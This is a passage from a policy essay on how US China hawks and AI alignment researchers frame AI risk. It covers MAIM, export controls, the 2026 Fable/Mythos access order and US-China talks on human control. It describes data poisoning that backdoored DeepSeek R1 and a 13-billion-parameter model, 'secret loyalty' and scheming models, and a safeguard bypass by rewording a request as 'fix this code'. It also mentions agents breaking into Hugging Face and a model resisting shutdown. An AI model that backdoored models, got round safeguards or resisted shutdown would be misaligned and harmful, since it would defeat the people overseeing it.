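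Gladstone's plan covers both weaponization and loss of control, but many of its measures address only one. Research on aligning AGI addresses loss of control and wouldn't prevent theft. Liability for people who let AI be weaponized does little about a model with the wrong goal. The proposed agency, which would license the most advanced AI development, could address both dangers. But it could also slow American companies down, so a hawk would accept it only if they believed loss of control was a real danger. Both groups could more easily support controls on the supply chain.

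*Superintelligence Strategy* goes furthest in combining the two concerns. Suppose China sees an American company close to building superintelligence. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the company lost control of it, and at America's mercy if the company kept control. Either way, Beijing has a reason to stop the project and easy ways to do it, such as bribing an employee, corrupting a training run or cutting the power. Washington can reason the same way about a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expect it to deter both countries from racing for a monopoly.

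Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an incompletely theorized agreement between enemies, who can support it without agreeing on which danger is the real one. A Chinese general who thinks loss of control is science fiction would still want to sabotage an American superintelligence, and an American hawk would want to sabotage a Chinese one. But MAIM depends on each government seeing what the other is building and judging it correctly, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want clear warnings, data centres far from cities and some form of inspection.

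Their other measures more clearly serve only one of the two concerns. Making chips in America protects against a crisis over Taiwan, and checking customers' identities keeps terrorists from getting models, but neither does much to keep a model under human control.

Mahmood warns at length about models that seem loyal but aren't, a subject close to the alignment researchers' but not the same. In 2025 a lone Western researcher planted manipulated text in public code repositories. DeepSeek collected the text to train its R1 model, and the researcher could then get past R1's safeguards. Another team found that 250 such documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, and that larger models didn't need more. Mahmood fears that Chinese agents could go further and give an American model a "secret loyalty", so that it works for Beijing wherever anyone uses it.

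A model that a foreign agent had made disloyal would behave much like the scheming models that alignment researchers worry about, and a good test for hidden goals could help with both. In Mahmood's testimony, however, a disloyal model always has a foreign agent behind it. Better guards and cleaner data might keep the agent out, but they wouldn't help if the goal had arisen in training without anyone planting it.

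Mahmood's whistleblower proposal would protect employees who report "AI security vulnerabilities". This is narrower than the complaints behind the proposal, since the three news stories he cites have headlines about employees who wanted to speak out on "AI risks" or "safety risks". A law with Mahmood's wording would protect an engineer who reported Chinese hackers in the company's network, but might not protect one who reported that the company's model resisted shutdown.

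Funding for CAISI comes closest to what Sunstein described. Mahmood reports that it has 20 to 30 full-time staff and has received $30 million since 2023, about an eleventh of what Britain has committed to its institute. He wants Congress to provide $50–100 million a year. An alignment researcher could support that, because people who can evaluate a Chinese model can also evaluate an American one. Mahmood and the researcher would disagree later about what the new staff should test for. Mahmood thinks CAISI could become the "first line of defense" against China's campaign, while the researcher would also want tests for loss of control.

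### One warning, several audiences

Mark Beall connects several of these groups. He co-wrote the Gladstone plan in 2024, and in June 2025 he spoke to the House China committee on behalf of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He still paired loss of control with weaponization, but his remedies had changed. The Gladstone plan called for a new regulator with licensing powers, criminal liability and an international AI agency. In 2025 he proposed faster adoption with less regulation, classified testing and a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

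The difference in audience may partly explain this, but the government had also changed. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described an administration and a Congress that wanted to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating AI. A plan for a powerful regulator had much less chance of being adopted in 2025 than a year earlier, regardless of the audience. Beall also had two co-authors in 2024, so the regulator may have mattered more to them than to him.

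The emphasis of Gladstone's warnings also changed with the audience. In the executive summary for officials, Harris and colleagues compare AI to weapons of mass destruction and mention human extinction only in a footnote that defines "catastrophic risks". GZERO Media ran an interview with Jeremie Harris for general readers under the headline *Avoiding extinction*. Editors usually write the headlines, so this one is better evidence of what journalists expect to interest readers than of his own views.

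By April 2026 Gladstone had become a source on Chinese spying. Mahmood cites the company's 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* twice, first for insiders' belief that foreign states regularly steal the weights of the best models. The second citation is for a joke among researchers at one American company that it should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. Mahmood's testimony to the committee doesn't mention that Gladstone also worried about loss of control.

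The hawks also disagreed among themselves. Mahmood cites the commission's proposed Manhattan Project as a form of nationalization and responds that American AI "thrives under private competition". He treats nationalization as something a desperate China might try.

### Laboratory security

Better security at AI companies ought to be the easiest thing for hawks and alignment researchers to agree on. Hawks want it to prevent theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to Mahmood, Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI work, meant for China's national AI programme. The theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief could use the model at once without paying to train it. Anthropic's head of information security said in 2023 that protecting the weights, "that one file", took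 up almost half of his time.

Alignment researchers don't want stolen models running without safeguards either. They also want security because a secure building can keep a model in. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "boxing", which means cutting a system off from outside networks or confining it to an artificial environment. A strict limit on how much data can leave a data centre would slow down both a spy copying the weights and a model copying itself. Tighter containment might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

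Both groups can also explain why companies won't do enough by themselves. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (the level meant to protect against the most capable states), Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign government plants a backdoor to use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. Harris and colleagues make a similar point about safety and security together. A government rule for all companies would solve this problem, whichever danger a group is worried about.

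The agreement weakens once someone has to write the rule. Mahmood wants the rule to stop Beijing. Congress has already told the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI contractors, but set no deadline. Mahmood would require the Pentagon to finish them within months and let it apply them to every large AI developer, including those that no longer sell to the military. At the time, this would have given the Pentagon new authority over Anthropic a few weeks after it declared the company a supply-chain risk. Many alignment researchers would like the standards but would not want the Pentagon to enforce them.

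Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately set a lower security goal. They want companies to withstand well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but call security against a superpower "implausible". They write that Chinese citizens make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. That level of security would require removing these researchers, which would send talent abroad, and moving the remaining staff somewhere isolated. Mahmood sees these researchers as a danger because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, but he doesn't recommend removing them.

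The MAIM argument gives another reason for imperfect security, which is that deterrence works only if the United States and China can each tell roughly what the other's companies are building. If no spy could get into an American laboratory, Beijing wouldn't know what was being built there and might, out of fear, attack a data centre that was only running chatbots. A hawk who wants American secrets kept from China can't accept this reasoning, though he might still sign a joint letter on laboratory security with people who do.

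Outside evaluators are a more immediate difficulty. To find out whether a model has hidden goals, they may need to study its weights, run it without its usual safeguards and read about its training, which is the same access spies want. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the standard security rule that only people who need the weights should have them, but this doesn't settle whether an independent critic of the company needs them. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models shows how security rules could shut out evaluators. Read literally, it would exclude a British government tester as well as a Chinese spy.

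Mahmood does propose outside checks, in which the National Security Agency would stage attacks on AI companies that volunteer, looking for ways to steal or poison a model. These checks wouldn't necessarily show whether the model was safe when its rightful owner used it, and the public might never see the results.

Some people are trying to keep security measures from shutting out evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists a project on a recent executive order about advanced AI. The project would add independent assessment and publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", which would at least let rejected evaluators object. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect an AI project's code on site and report only whether the project was following the rules, so that no human inspector could carry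 secrets home. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would still have to trust the AI inspector.

One of their security proposals would make an evaluator's work harder. They suggest that companies announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that they have put backdoors in their own models, so that a thief would be afraid to use a stolen copy. An outside tester who found a backdoor would then have to ask whether the company had put it there.

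### Is it wise to speak to both sides at once?

People who worry about loss of control have an obvious motive for talking about China. Leicht observes in *The Devil You Know* that there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". (Many members of the effective altruism movement work on AI risk.) Republicans could therefore attack safety advocates without political consequences. The hawks, by contrast, had a committee, a bipartisan majority and the attention of the White House. Stix and Maas had earlier made the general argument that policymakers listen to a united group of experts but treat a divided one as a set of lobbies.

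Leicht reports that the China committee's seriousness about AGI had revived hopes of getting safety rules through national security. He doubts these hopes, arguing that members of Congress like to talk about AGI while someone else is governing but might act differently once they have to make the decisions. He thinks safety advocates who help push the technology industry's allies out of the administration could end up with populists who understand AI less well. He fears this would, among other things, move work relevant to safety "further into secrecy and beyond public oversight".

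He himself recommended an open bargain with those industry allies, covering federal rules for the most advanced AI and limits on state laws. In a bargain, each side knows what it is giving up. An ambiguous phrase can win support with fewer concessions, but a senator who voted for "securing AI" to beat China has made no promise about human control and can fairly say so later.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of this kind feeds a race. Garrison Lovely made this charge against the commission the day it published its report. His article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence behind the commission's proposal "threadbare". Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission gave no specific plan for the investment. Khlaaf and Myers West, as described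 earlier, make a similar charge against AI safety groups.

Researchers warn that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and that nobody knows how to control it. A hawk who believes only the first claim has a new reason to build it quickly, which could start a race. The commission's recommendation reads like the work of such a hawk. It describes machines that would outthink everyone at everything, with no doubt about who would control them. The commissioners may not have got the idea from alignment researchers, though. As Harris and colleagues point out, the leading AI companies had themselves announced that they intended or expected to reach AGI by 2030 or sooner.

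Even officials who hear both concerns might accept the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. They compare this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of three in a million. But Germany had surrendered before the scientists tested the bomb, so they were no longer at risk of losing a race to Germany.

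There is little evidence that anybody has used double meanings on purpose. Harris and colleagues list weaponization and loss of control side by side and define the second. Hendrycks and colleagues give loss of control its own section and openly recommend looking at AI "through a national security lens". Both groups chose language that would interest defence officials, but they explained what it meant. Mahmood's silence about misaligned models might be tactical, but it might equally reflect his own view of the risks or the subject of the hearing, which was Chinese theft. Proving intent would require something like a private strategy memo or an admission, and none of the four documents contains one.

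*Superintelligence Strategy* also shows that security language doesn't always encourage racing, because Hendrycks and colleagues used it to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. They told hawks that a bid for monopoly would make America less safe, which a hawk could accept without caring about alignment. Lovely and other critics of the arms race may not be reassured, since the paper proposes instead that two nuclear powers threaten each other's data centres.

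## Do export controls serve both meanings?

Export controls have supporters in both groups. Feith supports them as a way to keep China behind. Harris and colleagues recommended them to slow the spread of dangerous AI, and Amodei lists them among his remedies. Denying China chips serves the hawks' purpose directly. It helps people keep control of AI systems only if somebody uses the extra time for safety work, and the American chip rules of 2026 don't require anyone to do so.

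### How an export control works

An export control usually requires the seller to get a licence, rather than banning the sale outright. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant it. BIS can write a rule that applies to all exporters, or it can send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

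Chips are the easiest thing to control because somebody has to ship them. The customer's home country matters as well as the destination, and in May guidance BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. BIS has also loosened the rules. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to review applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access.

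Cloud access is harder to control. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia doesn't import anything, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change that.

Model weights fit the law better than cloud access does, since a person can send a file of weights abroad. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule offered American models and large clusters of chips to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Most people who use an American model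 never receive its weights anyway, because they send questions to the company's computers and get answers back.

### From fewer developers to less danger

The hawks defend chip controls with the argument Feith made to the Senate, that China can't keep up without the best chips. Alignment researchers who support the controls argue that they reduce the number of developers who can build dangerous systems, and give the remaining ones more time to make those systems safe.

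Washington's main debate over export controls is about how to beat China, and neither side makes the alignment researchers' case. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, describes the two sides in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Hawks want to keep American technology at home, while their opponents want to sell it everywhere so that nobody buys Chinese. Reinsch thinks both are wrong and compares the contest to a marathon, in which "running faster" works better than tripping the other runner. That advice would not reassure alignment researchers who want to slow down.

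Zilan Qian challenged the researchers' case in a post called *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to Silicon Ranch's reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian objected that American researchers treat export controls and AI safety as the same thing. They tell Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assume that anyone who cares about safety will approve, or even help. Qian argued that this damages the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere.

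The reply accepts that American researchers behave this way, and calls it "folly". But it maintains that export controls really are AI safety, and it blames the behaviour on a faulty chain of reasoning about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe):

1. AI safety aims to reduce existential risk, and people of every nationality want that.
2. The spread of AI increases existential risk.
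3. Export controls limit the spread of AI.
4. Export controls therefore reduce existential risk, so everyone should support them.

Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but people want other things too. A Chinese researcher might consider an American monopoly on powerful AI a more likely disaster than extinction. Qian explains this with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

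The claim that spread increases risk is plausible, because each new developer could make a fatal mistake. But risk also depends on whether developers are racing, and two companies in a race might take more risks than five that aren't. Chip controls also do nothing about the American companies, which are ahead and will therefore probably build the first system that could escape human direction.

Whether export controls limit the spread of AI is a disputed question of fact. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that they backfired. After three years of tightening, China's best models were closer to America's than before. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models with published weights rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The paper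 suggests that the controls may have pushed China into building cheap models and giving them away, which would have increased the spread of AI.

The figures don't prove this. Nobody knows how close China would have come with unlimited chips, and by the estimate Feith quoted, smugglers had supplied about a third of China's computing power, so the controls were never fully in force. OpenRouter traffic reflects price as well as ability. But chip controls can't recall a model that anyone can download. Beijing might restrict such models itself. The Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how the companies release weights.

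Even if all the other steps are right, it doesn't follow that everyone should support export controls. Somebody still keeps the technology under export controls, and the reply to Qian says American researchers forget to ask "who gets to hold the keys". The holder could be the United States alone, a group of democracies, or the United States and China together. A researcher who cared only about the number of developers would welcome a rule that cut America's companies from five to two and left China's alone, but a hawk would be horrified by it.

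The reply also widens "AI safety" to include what governments do with AI, such as mass surveillance. Under that definition, keeping chips from an authoritarian state counts as safety whether or not it makes any AI system easier to control. So part of the disagreement with Qian is about what "AI safety" means. Both posts advise American researchers not to expect Chinese support.

### What a year's lead is worth

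Suppose American companies are 24 months away from a system powerful enough to escape human control. Chinese companies are seven months behind them, the gap that Mahmood estimated. A new export rule then delays the Chinese companies by a year. Suppose also that such a system has a 10% chance of escaping, and that a year of extra safety work before its completion would halve this. (These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

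| Use of the extra year | American system arrives | Chinese system arrives | American lead | Chance that the American system escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export rule | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months | 10% |
| None of it on safety | Month 24 | Month 43 | 19 months | 10% |
| Half of it on safety | Month 30 | Month 43 | 13 months | 7.5% |
| All of it on safety | Month 36 | Month 43 | 7 months | 5% |

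If American companies spend none of the year on safety, their lead nearly triples, but their own system is just as likely to escape. The Chinese system arrives a year later, which helps somewhat, but it will be just as dangerous unless someone uses the year to develop better safety methods and Chinese developers adopt them.

A hawk would spend the year building more capable models, getting them to the armed forces and selling them to allies. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the purpose of one chip bill as giving America "more time to advance domestic AI capabilities". An alignment researcher would spend the year looking for hidden goals in models and testing whether people can reliably stop the models, and would delay the next big training run until the results were good. To the hawk, the last row of the table looks like a waste, since America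 ends up with the same seven months it started with. A hawk who took loss of control seriously might settle for the row above.

In practice, neither the hawks nor the alignment researchers decide how to use the lead. Several competing American companies hold it, and they may well spend the year racing one another. Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that these companies used to argue that they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. A longer lead weakens that excuse but doesn't force them to slow down.

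To serve both purposes, an export rule would therefore need to be paired with a domestic rule, such as compulsory testing before release. Amodei asked for something like this in June 2026. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks including loss of control. Two days later the government used a different method to stop his company's newest models.

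### The order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defending against hackers. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

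Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy, reported that Lutnick did give a general reason, warning of an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries would get hold of the models.

A much smaller event prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got it to identify flaws in some software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's paper, said that Fable had refused to review the software for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account (as thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*) and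 concludes that there was no jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Keeping that demonstration from China therefore achieved nothing. Officials could still worry that a method that got past the safeguards once would later produce something worse.

#### What the order controlled

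"Control" in this order meant government permission, but it was less clear what needed that permission. Rozenshtein lists three possibilities: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, but Fable's users never received them.

The blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) explains the difficulty with the other two. Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the access releases the technology itself. Somebody who asks Fable a question sees neither its weights nor its code. Commerce could argue that the answers release the technology because a rival with enough of them can distil a copy. But a skilled programmer can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and BIS doesn't treat giving a foreigner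 the program as a deemed export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, and the government lifted it a week later.

All three possibilities concern who has access to a model, not whether people can direct it. If officials had thought Fable might escape its operators, letting Americans keep running it would have made little sense. Read literally, the order allowed an American criminal to use the jailbreak but barred a British hospital from using Fable at all.

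But officials wanted more than the order required. Lutnick was using a law about foreigners to take the model away from everyone. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that when Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," Lutnick answered, "That's the point."

David Sacks, a White House adviser, explained the decision by writing that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). By "safety" he meant protection against people using Fable as a cyber weapon.

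Albergotti's own scoop suggested that rivalry with China was one motive. One source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never mentioned this to the company. Mowshowitz, relying on The Verge, thinks somebody confused this with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

When Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption for British users, Washington refused. A source briefed on the decision told The Post, "We can't have frontier models running amok." The source was explaining why British users couldn't log in, but an alignment researcher would naturally take the phrase to mean models that nobody can control.

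#### How commentators read it

Few commentators thought the order was about loss of human control. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described it as an arbitrary form of the AI licensing regime that many safety advocates had wanted. The article could not determine whether the government feared the model or wanted to crush a company it disliked. Dean Ball was also unsure, writing that the order could be "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another Transformer commentary, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, said of what the order had achieved, "Not safety, that's for sure."

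Others judged the order as a measure against rivals. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), said the models' reported capabilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it called requiring a licence for foreigners from every country "without precedent". James Lewis, in CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, thought the order failed even against China, which already had similar hacking tools. "We're not denying China very much," he wrote. Lewis also dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence, so he wouldn't have accepted the researchers' justification either.

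*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) considers two tests for whether a model is dangerous enough to control. Under the first, the government would control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. By that test, the Amazon jailbreak was a poor reason to act. Under the second, the government would control any model with a dangerous ability, however common the ability is. That would cover nearly every advanced model, but Hoefer points out that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. Alignment researchers often make the same argument for caution. But both tests measure what a model can do for its user, so a model could pass either one and still be hard to stop.

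Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wanted to know which test Lutnick had used. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether he had held them to the same standard. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation fits the argument about proliferation but doesn't distinguish the hawks' version of that argument from the researchers'.

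#### How it ended

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and to report malicious use. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments.

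*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick announced the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He was using the word in its political sense. The main technical change Anthropic had described was to a program that screens requests, not to the model itself.

### Remote access to chips

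A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses cloud computing by regulating the chips, which avoids the question of whether using a distant computer is an export. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

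Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among several linked data centres, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Because BIS fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will divert chips, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for some American companies.

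The same rule formally removed model weights from the control list by repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule. This happened five months after the government had stopped foreigners from using two models. The government can still send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The rule that BIS (2026) announced is about who may rent computers. The announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", and a researcher who saw only the headline, which mentions "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology", might expect a rule about superintelligent systems. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading the existing chip controls and to protect national security. The announcement doesn't mention keeping AI under human control.

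Silicon Ranch had proposed almost the opposite policy, in which America would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies use plenty of cloud computing, monitored for dangerous work. This appeals to alignment researchers because a cloud company can notice a dangerous training run and cut it off, while nobody in America can switch off a chip in a Chinese building. A hawk would object that Chinese companies still get the computing power.

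The November rule is closer to the hawk's view, because the threshold depends on where the customer is based and how much computing power it gets, not on how it uses that power. The limit therefore applies to a Chinese team's research on controlling AI but not to an American company's training run, even a reckless one.

The Chip Security Act could serve both groups better. The bill, which Wired-Gov reported in April was making its way through Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Hawks want location checks to catch smugglers. Alignment researchers could use the same records to enforce an agreement to slow AI development, since nobody can check a limit on large training runs without knowing where the chips are. Officials could run the checks without deciding which purpose mattered more.

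### Do controls harm cooperation on safety?

Qian also objects that controls make China less willing to cooperate. Safety methods developed in America protect people from a Chinese system only if Chinese developers use them, and developers are less likely to take advice from a country that is trying to hold them back. A different scholar, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, argues that technology barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide (The East is Read, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*).

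*Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that different people do the two jobs. The American government and RAND work on controls, while organisations such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers about safety. Some of these talks, such as those on companies' safety frameworks, succeeded while the controls were in force. Chinese companies and officials also have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that controls hinder cooperation somewhat, but argues that having both controls and cooperation is better than having either alone. Its model is nuclear policy, in which countries try to stop the spread of weapons and still help one another with reactor safety.

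This works only while Chinese researchers can tell the two jobs apart, and Americans who call export controls "AI safety" make that harder. So even someone who rejects Qian's definition of safety has a good reason to follow the advice about wording. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because researchers often need to test safety methods on the most advanced models, which a control like the June order withholds.

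The June order also threatened safety cooperation between allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and Mowshowitz noted the concern that the order would shut the institute out.

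## Do Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by "human control"?

Washington and Beijing have kept talking about AI while the United States tightened its chip rules. Officials on both sides say people must stay in charge of AI, but it isn't clear that they mean the same thing. The only written promise both governments have made about human control concerns nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping's version of human control covers AI in general, while the version Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026 covers military decisions. Translation makes them harder to compare, because the Chinese words for "safe" and "controllable" each have several meanings for which English uses separate words.

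### *Anquan* and *kekong*

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI, according to Xinhua's official English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in the headline and "security risks" in the line below it. Both translations are correct, but they suggest different dangers to English readers.

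The same thing happens when English is translated into Chinese. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Russian state agency's report in Chinese, quotes Trump as saying they would draw up *anquan* rules together. If "*anquan* rules" translates "guardrails", as seems likely, Chinese readers saw a term that could equally mean rules against spies.

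*Kekong* means "controllable", and Chinese officials use it for at least three kinds of control.

| Chinese phrase | Official text | Usual English | Who should control what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *anquan kekong* | Principles from an expert committee set up by the science ministry, 2019 | "Safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable" | People control an AI system |
| *keguan kekong* | Xi's speech to propaganda officials, August 2013 | "Manageable and controllable" | The state controls the internet |
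| *zizhu kekong* | Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Independent and controllable" | China controls its own chips and software |

The 2019 principles list controllability beside transparency, explainability and reliability, all properties an engineer could try to test. In the 2013 speech, Xi wanted the authorities to be able to manage what happens online. *Zizhu kekong* describes where a system's technology comes from, not how the system behaves, so a model that ran on Huawei chips and Chinese software would qualify even if it ignored every order.

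*Zizhu kekong* is therefore the Chinese counterpart of the American hawks' concern about losing technology to a rival. When Americans read that Beijing wants "controllable AI", the phrase may refer to a plan to stop buying from Nvidia. Xi used "controllable" in both senses in his remarks of April 2025, when he also asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi's phrase in Shenzhen, that AI should always remain "under human control", is less ambiguous, but it isn't new. It appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, as something developers should ensure. The same document opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which Beijing mainly means American export controls. So when Xi repeated the phrase three years later, he was using standard language, not making a concession to Trump.

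### The nuclear promise

"Human control" can mean that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that people decide whether to use military force more generally, or that people can stop any advanced AI. A government could leave all its nuclear decisions to people while its companies built an AI system that nobody could switch off.

The nuclear promise followed unsuccessful talks. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in November 2023, their governments agreed to a dialogue on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch". Washington sent technical experts led by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, whereas Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

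The two delegations also worried about different things. In 2024 the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to the news feature *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the reporters that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

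In Lima that November, Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, likewise reports that the leaders confirmed that people should keep control of that decision. It adds that they agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, which doesn't rule out any particular weapon.

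Even in their nuclear promise, the leaders mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes the promise more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI could still watch for incoming missiles and report to a president that 200 were on their way. The president would then make the decision, but based on the AI's report and possibly within minutes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the Biden-era talks to be modest.

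### September 2026: one dialogue with two names

The Trump administration didn't resume the talks until 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced it first. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that Trump and Bessent then confirmed it informally, but that the White House had not yet announced it.

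Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the two sides to use the first meeting to "try to agree to some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent was to lead the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

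After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, each government published its own account of the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
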